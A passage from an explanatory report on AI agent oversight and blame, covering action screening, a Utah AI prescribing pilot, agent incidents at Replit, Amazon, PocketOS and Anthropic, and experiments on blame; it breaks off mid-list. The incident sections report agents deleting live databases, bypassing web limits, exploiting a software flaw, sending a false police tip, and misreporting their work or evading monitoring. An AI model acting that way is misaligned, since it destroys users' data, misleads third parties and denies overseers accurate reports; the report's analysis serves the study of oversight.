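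Screening can miss a harmful action, which is a reason to combine it with limits and ways to undo actions, rather than to go back to approval prompts. A missed file deletion does little harm in a project with good backups, but even a very low miss rate may be too high if the agent could delete the only copy of a customer database.

Screening can also make better use of a person's time. Suppose that 20 of an agent's 100,000 actions are harmful and that the screen has the error rates Anthropic published in March. The screen would block about 17 of the harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. If a person reviewed only the blocked actions, about 1 in 25 would be harmful, compared with 1 in 5,000 if she had to approve every action. She would have far fewer decisions to make and more reason to take each one seriously, but she would never see the three harmful actions that the screen allowed.

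Auto mode refers fewer cases to people than this, because the agent normally tries another approach first. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases where the software lacks the evidence to decide, and telling them what is missing. That would suit requests where consent is unclear, because the user can say what she meant. But it might not catch most of auto mode's misses, because the screening model rated the evidence as sufficient in those cases. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

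### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

A deployer can also begin with full human review and relax it as results come in. Utah is trying this in medicine. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Patients answer questions and photograph their faces, and the AI proposes a treatment. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, it can prescribe only medicines applied to the skin, and anything else goes to a clinician.

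Physician review loosens in three stages, as set out in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
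- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a clinician.

The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and obtain the state's written approval before moving to the next stage. Many Claude Code users, by contrast, switch to automatic approval whenever they feel comfortable with the agent.

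These targets are useful, but they involve few patients. As with the travel employee's clean record, 100 patients without a serious adverse event are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. After 500 such patients, the limit is about 0.6%. Agreement could also overstate how good the AI is. If physicians see its prescription before forming their own view, automation bias may lead them to accept choices they would not have made. Agreement would be stronger evidence if physicians wrote their own prescription first, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for overseers generally.

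Sampling is better at revealing a pattern of mistakes than at catching a single one. A 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing any one bad prescription. If the AI issued ten bad prescriptions in a month, the sample would include at least one about 65% of the time. By then the patients might already be using the medicine, so the pilot depends on patients reporting problems and on the treatments being low-risk. Acne is therefore a sensible place to start, but for the same reason, success there would be weak evidence for letting AI prescribe more dangerous drugs.

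An earlier Utah pilot used a similar design for renewing existing prescriptions. The company Doctronic had to have physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The state's Medical Licensing Board still sent a letter in April 2026 urging officials to suspend the pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The director of Utah's AI policy office told KSL that members of the board were involved in developing the acne pilot.

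### Who answers when software does the approving?

For the first 100 acne patients, two physicians have approved each prescription and can explain why. In the pilot's last stage, no physician will see most prescriptions before they reach patients. Utah addresses part of this problem by contract, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and the companies behind Nolla. The agreement makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. The company's terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. Patients who suffer physical harm keep any legal remedies that the agreement does not expressly waive.

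A patient with a bad reaction therefore knows which company to approach, but a company can pay compensation without being able to explain why its AI chose a particular medicine. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement of Nolla's technology, but state officials have to approve each loosening of review in writing, and they could also reasonably have to justify that decision if it turned out badly.

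It is harder to say who is responsible when a coding agent deletes a database in auto mode, because neither Anthropic, the user's employer nor the user approved the deletion itself. Anthropic built the screening model and wrote its standard rules. The employer may have changed those rules or required everyone to use the mode. The user gave the agent its task, but may never have chosen automatic screening, since it is now the default.

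With manual approval, a person clicks to approve each action, although the click is poor evidence that anyone examined it. Automated screening has people make the important decisions earlier, when they choose the screen, accept its error rate and decide what the agent can access. Some philosophers think that setting limits beforehand can make a person answerable for what follows.

If the travel company replaced its approval prompts with an automated screen that missed 17% of wrong cancellations, a manager could reasonably have to explain why that rate was acceptable and why the agent could cancel a room without first asking the customer. She could answer those questions only if someone had measured the rate before the company deployed the agent. The company would also have to make answering them part of her job. Otherwise, a stranded customer who asked who had approved the cancellation might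 be told only that the software approved it.

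## Who was blamed when agents caused damage?

When an agent does damage, the companies involved often disagree in public about whose fault it was. Four incidents between July 2025 and October 2026 each ended differently. Replit's chief executive accepted a user's complaint about the company's agent. Amazon attributed an outage to "user error". The software company PocketOS and its hosting provider blamed each other. In the fourth incident, no other party could be blamed because Anthropic was the agent's developer, deployer and user.

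### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it to an AI agent. Fortune reported in July 2025 that the agent deleted the live database, which held real data. Replit did not yet automatically separate that database from the one used for development, so an agent working on unfinished software could reach both.

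Lemkin thought he had already intervened. The project was under a "code and action freeze", during which nothing was supposed to change, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. But the freeze was evidently only an instruction, because the software still let the agent delete the data.

The agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, then told Lemkin that rolling back the database would not restore them. That was wrong, and he recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good.

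Lemkin asked how anyone could use the product for live software "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. In a confession that made the headline, the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had panicked. The confession is weak evidence of what went wrong, since the agent had just been wrong about the rollback. Lemkin said afterwards that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

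Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system, both of which protect users who aren't paying attention. It also began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon uses and sells. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let it make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* (2026).

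The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of whoever ran them and gave them the same permissions. Amazon agreed that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless a user configures it differently, but neither account establishes whether the engineer had turned those requests off or had approved the deletion. Such changes normally required a second person's approval, but the newspaper reported that the engineers didn't need it in this case.

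In a rebuttal published in February 2026, Amazon said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. A senior AWS employee had told the Financial Times that outages involving AI tools were "small but entirely foreseeable".

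The two accounts are compatible. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* (2026) points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. If Kiro did, the outage required both the excessive permissions and the agent's choice to use them to delete it. Amazon's argument shows that the permissions were a cause, but an engineer with the same permissions might have fixed the problem without deleting anything.

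"User error" is also ambiguous because Amazon did not say who had misconfigured the access. If someone other than the engineer running Kiro did, the engineer's mistake was to use permissions that the organisation had wrongly provided. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, with or without AI. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems and added staff training.

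Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company. In March 2026, after reports about outages on its shopping site, Amazon published another rebuttal. It said that only one of those incidents had involved AI tools and that "our systems allowed" a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. This wording puts more of the responsibility on the company's own systems. But *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents and that, according to CNBC, the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss it.

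### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS provides software for car-rental firms to manage bookings. It was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent in Cursor, an AI code editor. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. When a login credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's software.

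The agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs. According to Techzine, the token was meant for a limited function but gave broad permissions on Railway. With a single command, the agent deleted the volume that held both the live database and its backups. Railway did not ask for confirmation. This took nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, so nobody watching could realistically have stepped in.

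The outage lasted about 30 hours. Rental firms lost recent bookings and customer records, and PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup. Railway later told Chandler that it had restored the data.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, directed most of his criticism at Railway, for deleting data without confirmation and for issuing tokens with "blanket permissions". He also accused Cursor of making false claims about its safeguards. Railway's spokesperson, Sarah Bedell, attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" that had been given a token with full permissions. Four organisations contributed to the damage:

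- PocketOS, the user, left a powerful token within the agent's reach and had no recent backup outside the volume.
- Cursor made the agent. Its documentation advertised protection against destructive actions, according to Crane, but the agent still deleted the volume.
- Anthropic developed the model that chose to delete the volume. By the agent's own account, it guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment and did not check Railway's documentation.
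- Railway, the hosting company, accepted the command through an old interface that deleted data at once, although its dashboard and command-line tool already delayed deletions.

The agent later quoted a rule that prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user requested them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command, so the rule as quoted did not clearly cover what the agent did. Even a clearer rule would have worked only if the model had followed it.

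Chandler quotes no response from Cursor or Anthropic. Railway changed the old interface to delay deletions too, which protects customers from mistaken commands by either agents or people.

### Anthropic's agents on real websites, October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude used real websites in ways Anthropic had not intended. In some, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or accessed data that required a token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool, or submitted sensitive forms it should have left alone.

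On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, writing as if it might know something about a case. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model had live access to the web, and no published account mentions a person checking the form before it was sent.

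Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. It found the incidents during a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* (Sizov, 2026). The police then found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic says the incidents it has identified had "minimal real-world impact". The tip had minimal impact because of how the website handled it, as Anthropic learned of it too late to withdraw it.

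The police said that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. That explanation fits the link-shortening well. It fits the false tip less well, because whoever designed the task could have foreseen that an agent performing invented tasks on random webpages was likely to reach a sensitive form eventually.

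*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

### Would human approval have prevented the damage?

| | Replit | Amazon's Kiro | PocketOS | Anthropic (false tip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Building software | Changing a live system | Routine work in a test environment | Carrying out invented tasks on random webpages |
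| **Permissions** | Could reach the live database | Same as the engineer's, which were too broad | Token with broad permissions | Live web access |
| **Chance to intervene** | Instruction to wait for approval, not enforced | Approval requests by default, but no second reviewer | None once the command was sent | No check reported before the form was sent |
| **Damage** | Records deleted, then recovered | 13-hour outage of one service, according to press sources | 30-hour outage and missing bookings | False tip, marked as spam |
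| **Who blamed whom** | User blamed Replit, which agreed | Amazon blamed user error, while press sources pointed to the agent | PocketOS blamed Railway and Cursor, and Railway blamed the customer's AI | Police held technology companies responsible, and Anthropic cited its model's behaviour |
| **Main change** | Separate databases, better rollback | Mandatory peer review | Delayed deletion | No live web access in internal evaluations |

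An approval step would probably have prevented some of this damage, but only if software had enforced it. Lemkin's agent already had instructions to wait for approval. If Replit's software had blocked the deletion until he agreed, he would have had good reason to refuse, since he wanted nothing to change. A person who saw that Claude was about to send a murder tip to the police would presumably have stopped it.

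At PocketOS, the effect of an approval prompt would have depended largely on its wording. The agent apparently mistook the volume it was deleting for a test volume. A prompt based on that mistake would have described a harmless-looking clean-up, and Crane might have approved it. A prompt from Railway could have shown him that the volume held the live database and all its backups.

Nobody can say what approval would have achieved in the Kiro case without knowing whether the engineer had already approved the deletion. If the engineer had, the approval step failed to prevent the outage. If the engineer had turned off approval requests, the outage is an example of a user disabling an optional safeguard. A second reviewer might have helped in either case, but might also have trusted the engineer's judgement or the agent's explanation.

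Even clear prompts often fail, as they did with Anthropic's paid testers. Lemkin and Crane had far more to lose than the testers and might have been more careful, but that doesn't mean they would have caught the one request that mattered.

Other safeguards would have depended less on people paying attention. Separate databases would have kept Replit's agent away from the live data. A delay before deletion would have given PocketOS time to notice the mistake, and a rule against submitting forms on real websites would have stopped the false tip. Each has drawbacks, however. For example, Anthropic's evaluations can no longer test how its models behave on the live web.

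### Does blame fall on the person nearest the agent?

The person nearest an agent can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The Kiro case is the closest example. Amazon blamed "user error", although its rules had let an engineer change a live system without a second reviewer. But Amazon did not publicly name the engineer, and none of the reports mentions disciplinary action.

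In the Replit case, Lemkin was the person nearest the agent, but Replit's chief executive accepted that the product was at fault. In the PocketOS case, Crane's company was the user, and he blamed his suppliers. Railway put some of the blame back on him by referring to a "rogue customer AI", but it also fixed its own interface. In Philadelphia, the police criticised technology companies, not whichever employee had set the task.

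Sometimes the person using the agent volunteers to take the blame. In early 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it deleted the live database of his online courses. According to Nolan, the cause was a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, so the software could not tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. AWS helped him restore the data. He then added backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, but Chandler notes that none of the measures he described changed the agent itself.

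These cases suggest that blame depends partly on who describes the incident to the public. Lemkin and Crane were customers who could complain publicly, and their suppliers had a commercial reason to satisfy them. The AWS engineer was an employee whose employer described the mistake to the public. Employees who oversee agents may therefore be more exposed to blame than customers are. But five incidents are far too few to establish a pattern, and the people involved made different mistakes.

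A company's changes after an incident can be better evidence of what it could have done than its statements about blame. The Decoder argues that Amazon's new safeguards fit poorly with its claim that the outage was simply user error. The safeguards show that Amazon could have required peer review earlier, but not that the agent was at fault, because a company can sensibly add a safeguard against human mistakes. Railway could likewise have delayed deletions in its old interface before April, whoever was responsible for the token.

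### Why public cases are a poor guide to how often this happens

Public cases are not a representative sample. A founder with a large following who loses a database is likely to make the news, while an agent that damages a small company's files may never be mentioned outside the company. Successful interventions are even less visible, because if an engineer reads a prompt and refuses to delete a live system, there is no outage to report. Public cases leave out most of these successes, so they can't show how often human approval works.

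The people and companies who reported these incidents also had interests to protect. Crane had to reassure customers, and Railway had to defend its product. Amazon sells the kind of agent it said was not at fault. Anthropic chose what to publish about its own models and withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request. Its disclosure is still valuable because the police had not known about the tip. But a company that discloses more incidents than its competitors may be looking harder for them.

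Several reports can also rely on a single source, so the number of articles is a poor measure of how well established the facts are. Much of the coverage of PocketOS relies on Crane's account, and most articles about Kiro repeat the Financial Times's reporting.

These cases don't show how often agents cause damage. Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which counted 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which AI systems took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. Nobody can tell whether 698 is a lot without knowing how many tasks agents carried out in that time. An increase in such cases could mean that agents had become less reliable, or only that more people were using them and reporting problems.

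Studies of ordinary sessions can measure how often agents misbehave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some added code to a project's main version without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Most of this misbehaviour may have done no damage. The sessions came from a public dataset and the research organisation's own use of agents. Estimating how often agents cause harm would also require a record of what happened after each session, including the mistakes that somebody caught in time.

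## Whom do people blame for an agent's action, and when do overseers feel responsible?

When an AI does harm, people mostly blame whoever chose the harmful act, even if that was the AI. But they also blame a person whose job was to watch the AI and step in, and they make little allowance for how hard that job is. Researchers study these judgements by giving many people versions of a story that differ in only a few details, because real incidents differ in too many ways to compare.

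Fewer experiments have asked overseers how responsible they feel. In one experiment with a simulated drone, people felt less responsible only when software left them a single option.

### Who decided to hack the bank?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments in Britain and the United States. In the basic story, an AI used by millions of people hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after an exchange with a user, Henry Brown. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming the AI more did not require blaming Henry less.

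In the first experiment, 50 participants read that Henry asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that it decided by itself to hack the accounts. Mean blame was 78 for the AI and 45 for Henry. In the second experiment, some participants read that Henry had told the AI to get the money by hacking. They gave Henry 87 and the AI 47, although the AI had carried out the same theft.

| Who did what | Blame for Henry | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
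|---|---|---|---|
| Henry asks for money, the AI decides to hack (first experiment) | 45 | 78 | – |
| The same story (second experiment) | 50 | 74 | – |
| Henry tells the AI to hack | 87 | 47 | – |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | – |
| The AI asks for money, Henry decides to hack | 94 | 26 | – |
| The AI tells Henry to hack, and he does | 87 | 57 | – |
| Henry asks for money, the AI decides to hack, the developer had skimped on safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
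| Henry tells the AI to hack, the developer had ignored a warning from its tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |

Choosing the means seems to have mattered much more than choosing the goal. The scores were nearly the same whether Henry asked for money or the AI set that goal itself after reasoning that money would increase its influence. When the AI set the goal, Henry had only told it about his political plans and his wish to fund a campaign, but he still scored 49, so a middling score may reflect uncertainty as much as a firm view that he was at fault.

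The wording may explain part of the increase to 87. The researchers described Henry as "a malicious user" in the story where he ordered the hacking, but not in the one where he asked only for money. Participants also earned less than £1 for judging an invented crime, and might judge a real theft differently.

### Swapping the roles and adding a developer

Participants judged people more harshly than AI for the same choice. Henry scored 94 when the AI asked for money and he decided to hack the bank, while the AI scored 74 when it made that decision. When one explicitly ordered the other to hack, Henry scored 87 whether he gave the order or obeyed it, while the AI scored 57 for giving the order and 47 for obeying it.

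Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human. A person can refuse an order, so someone who obeys probably shares the aim behind it. Participants may have thought an AI was less free to refuse.

Participants blamed Henry less when a careless developer was also involved, but they did not blame the AI significantly less. In the version where Henry asked only for money, his blame score was 50 without the developer and 36 with the developer. His score was lower even though participants had a new reason to blame him. He had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to watch it continuously. But the two scores come from separately recruited groups, and the difference only just reached statistical significance.

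A final experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Participants rated the tool's blame at 79, the model's at 70 and Henry's at only 28, although his actions had not changed. They seem to have spread blame over however many culprits the story contained.

This could matter in real disputes, where the parties choose how to describe a system. People might blame the employee more for the lost hotel rooms if they hear only about her and the agent than if they also hear about the developer, the booking software and the manager who gave the agent cancellation rights.

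### Why drivers get more blame than their cars

Studies of partly automated cars have found almost the opposite pattern. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 people with driving licences. In their story, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then reaches a situation it cannot handle and prompts the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to take over, and the car crashes.

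Each participant read one of five versions of a story about a car crash. In one version, the driver was attentive. In the other four, the driver was distracted for a short or a long time, either deliberately, such as by looking for a podcast, or unintentionally, such as by thinking about dinner. Participants then rated how able the driver was to take control, and how responsible the driver, the car and its manufacturer were for the crash.

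Participants held the driver mainly responsible. In the statistical model, the driver scored more than 50 points above both the car and the manufacturer on a 100-point scale. Participants accepted that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but this did not lower the drivers' scores or shift responsibility to anyone else. Whether a driver had chosen to look away or had begun to daydream also made no significant difference.

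Beckers and colleagues argue that this is unreasonable, because supervising a machine for a long time makes people less able to take over. They call the mismatch a "culpability gap". Their participants may not have known about this problem, since the researchers did not explain it and 201 of the 250 had never or rarely driven such a car. The ratings show how much responsibility people assign to drivers, which may differ from how much drivers deserve.

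Several differences between the stories could explain why participants were harder on the driver than on Henry:

- **A duty to supervise.** Many participants wrote that the driver should have been watching, or had accepted that duty by choosing such a car. Henry had no stated duty in the basic story. In the version with a developer he did, and he still scored only 36, so a duty to supervise does not always attract heavy blame. Participants may have discounted a duty asserted by a developer that had neglected its own.
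- **The power to override.** The driver had a steering wheel. Beckers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its maker when the driver had no way to override it. Having the controls may matter more to people than having a realistic chance to use them in time.
- **The choice of means.** The AI chose a crime that Henry had not asked for. The car did not choose to do anything wrong. It reached the limit of its abilities and asked for help, so the last failure was the driver's.

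Carro and Lagnado also asked about blame, while Beckers and colleagues asked who was "responsible", which can also mean who caused the outcome or whose duty it was. Neither team varied all of these factors within one story, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

The booking case has elements of both stories. The agent chose the faulty surname rule, so people would probably put some of the blame on it if they judged as they did in the hacking experiments. But checking the list was the employee's job, and she could have refused. If people treated her like the driver, it might not help her much to show that the prompt had hidden the evidence she needed.

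### Do people blame machines more than humans?

Whom people blame depends partly on whether a human shares control. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies with 515 participants, who read about crashes caused by a driver's mistake. Some read about a human driver and others about an automated car making the same mistake. Overall, participants blamed the automated car somewhat more.

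Participants thought mistakes were more likely when a machine was driving, so this result did not come from expecting machines to drive better. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even when they expect less of them, but their data could not confirm this.

The result reverses when a human and a machine share the driving and both make a mistake. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an experiment by Awad and colleagues in which people put less blame on the machine in such cases. If people judge agents the same way, this would help explain how an overseer becomes a moral crumple zone.

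Average blame scores for an AI can also hide a disagreement about whether machines can deserve blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, asked 1,153 people across three studies about harmful decisions made by AI. People who thought machines were unsuitable targets for blame did not blame them, while everyone else blamed them as much as the humans involved. A mean of 50 could therefore come from two opposed groups, with few people scoring near 50 themselves.

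Lima and colleagues found that people strongly blamed both developers and users. A simple explanation of the AI's decision did not change how much people blamed them unless it revealed discrimination, for example by race or gender. People then blamed developers and users more, but did not blame the AI more. Some scholars have proposed explainable AI as a way to keep humans responsible for what machines do. These results suggest that an explanation affects blame mainly when it reveals something wrong.

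### When overseers feel responsible

Overseers can feel more or less responsible than outsiders judge them to be. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible overseers feel, using an online experiment in which 274 people each watched ten 40-second videos of a self-flying delivery drone.

Towards the end of each video, the drone ran into a problem such as strong wind or a low battery. Participants then saw six possible actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Simulated AI support let one group choose from all six actions and limited the other groups to four, two or one.

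In the first nine videos, exactly one action would save the drone, and the support always left that action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, and less as if they had caused the crash. Whether the others had two, four or six options made no significant difference. Only the single-option group was significantly more accurate than the rest, but the design guaranteed that gain because the one action they could select was always the right one.

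Designers therefore face a trade-off. Removing options can prevent mistakes, but an overseer with no real choice left feels less responsible for the outcome. Leaving a few options may not help, since cutting them from six to two did not make people feel less responsible but did not significantly improve their accuracy either. Accuracy rose only when the participant's own judgement added nothing. If software can reliably find the one right action, there is little safety reason to have a person select it.

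The person would be useful if the software made a mistake, but someone with a single option can only accept or reject it. Rejecting it would not have saved the drone, and participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions. Refusing an agent's permission prompt is more useful, since it usually stops the action.

How responsible people feel also doesn't reliably reflect what they could have done. Nobody could have saved the tenth drone, yet participants with several options felt more responsible for losing it than those with one. An organisation could exploit this by giving overseers options that don't work, so that they feel responsible for failures they cannot prevent. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that these should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight. A permission prompt that hides the relevant facts is close to a pseudo-choice,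 because the overseer lacks the information to choose well.

It is unclear whether the single-option group held someone else responsible instead. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper's abstract reports the same for ratings of the AI, but the paper's results include a significant difference between people with one option and people with six.

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, suggests that the effects of having no choice may grow over time. The single-option group felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and the gaps widened over the ten videos. Among participants with a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions, though success may have made them feel more autonomous. The typical session took 40 minutes and no real drone was at risk, so the experiment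 can't show how people would feel after months of supervising an agent.

### Vague instructions and cheating

People who give an AI only a goal may also find it easier to act dishonestly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid 597 people to report the results of ten die rolls. Participants earned 1 cent for reporting a one and 6 cents for reporting a six, so they could make more money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it.

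| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data from which the machine would learn | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, participants in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

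Köbis and colleagues think that people find it morally easier to cheat when they can give a machine vague instructions. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can gain as much money as someone who tells the machine to report every die roll of two as a six, but without having to state the lie.

The figure for the dial probably overstates deliberate cheating, because the researchers counted only one of its seven settings, "maximize accuracy", as honest. A participant who left the dial in the middle without much thought counted as partly cheating. The main findings still held when the researchers looked at the numbers reported instead. They also asked participants about their moral feelings but found no clear pattern in the answers, so the experiment shows that people cheated more when they could be vague, but not that they felt less responsible for it.

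Together with the hacking experiments, this suggests that users have an incentive to give an agent only a goal. A user who does so may get less blame if the agent does something wrong to reach it, and may also be more willing to let that happen. The travel employee had no such motive, but a manager who tells an agent to "cut refund costs this month" might prefer not to know how it does so.

The results were less alarming when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as most users of agents now do. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die task, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. That is similar to the share who cheated when they had to spell out every rule. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. But in a second task, declaring income for tax, they asked for slightly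 more cheating from machines than from humans.

The bigger difference was in how often agents obeyed. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they had a financial incentive to comply. AI models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which newer models have long since replaced, so those rates are weak evidence about today's agents. The findings about how people give instructions are less likely to be out of date.

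### Explaining decisions that software made

Some workers already have to answer for decisions they did not make. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who used AI at work. Five worked in banking, where automated software approved or refused loans and they had to tell the customers. One banker said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me."

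These bankers owed customers an explanation but often had none. A loan officer recalled that one of two friends in very similar circumstances got a loan and the other didn't. He could only say that he didn't know why and that he was sorry. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical events or natural disasters, and they thought the software had not properly accounted for those circumstances. They had few ways to add that information or change the result.

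Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record" and describe the wider problem as a mismatch between accountability and authority. The bankers wanted reasons they could pass on to customers, including what a customer could change to get a different answer. An explanation meant only for the software's operator might not provide this.

Of the other 11 workers, six were doctors, who used AI for advice and kept the final decision. Five worked in jobs such as restaurant work, recruitment and supply-chain analysis, where they were expected to follow the software's schedules or recommendations. One of these five, a recruiting director, could reject a recommendation but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

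Five bankers are too few to show how common the problem is. People in each type of role also came mostly from one kind of workplace, so the difficulties may have come from banking rather than AI. Bank staff could have faced similar questions about a distant credit department's decisions. The interviews predate today's agents, since the team published a design exercise from the same sessions in 2024. Loan software also makes a single decision, whereas an agent works through a series of steps.

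The recruiting director's remark still fits Sterz and colleagues' warning that overseers may let doubtful outputs stand if they have to justify overruling a system. At the travel company, the employee's manager might ask her the same day why she had refused 40 cancellations, but nobody would ask why she had approved them until a customer complained. The company could reduce the pressure to approve by spot-checking her approvals too and accepting "I couldn't tell from the prompt" as a good enough reason to refuse.

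## When is a person morally responsible for what an agent did?

Surveys of blame show whom people hold responsible, but people can be wrong. The participants who blamed distracted drivers for crashes, for example, may have been too harsh. To judge what someone deserves, philosophers usually ask whether she had enough control over what happened and knew enough about what she was doing. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition. People who approve an agent's actions often meet only the control condition. The employee at the travel company could have stopped the cancellations, but she did not know that 11 of the bookings were valid.

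It is usually clear who had control of an ordinary product. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gives the example of a candle. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Instructions, written or understood, give the user control because he learns from them what the product will do. The travel employee had no instructions saying that her agent would match bookings by surname, and the agent's developer had never seen those bookings.

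### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning while they work. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

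The argument has five premises, the last two of which later writers state more explicitly than Matthias did:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it and enough knowledge of how it will behave.
2. The maker of a learning machine can neither predict nor control what it does in a particular case.
3. The operator often cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast, handles too many variables or has information that she lacks.
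4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
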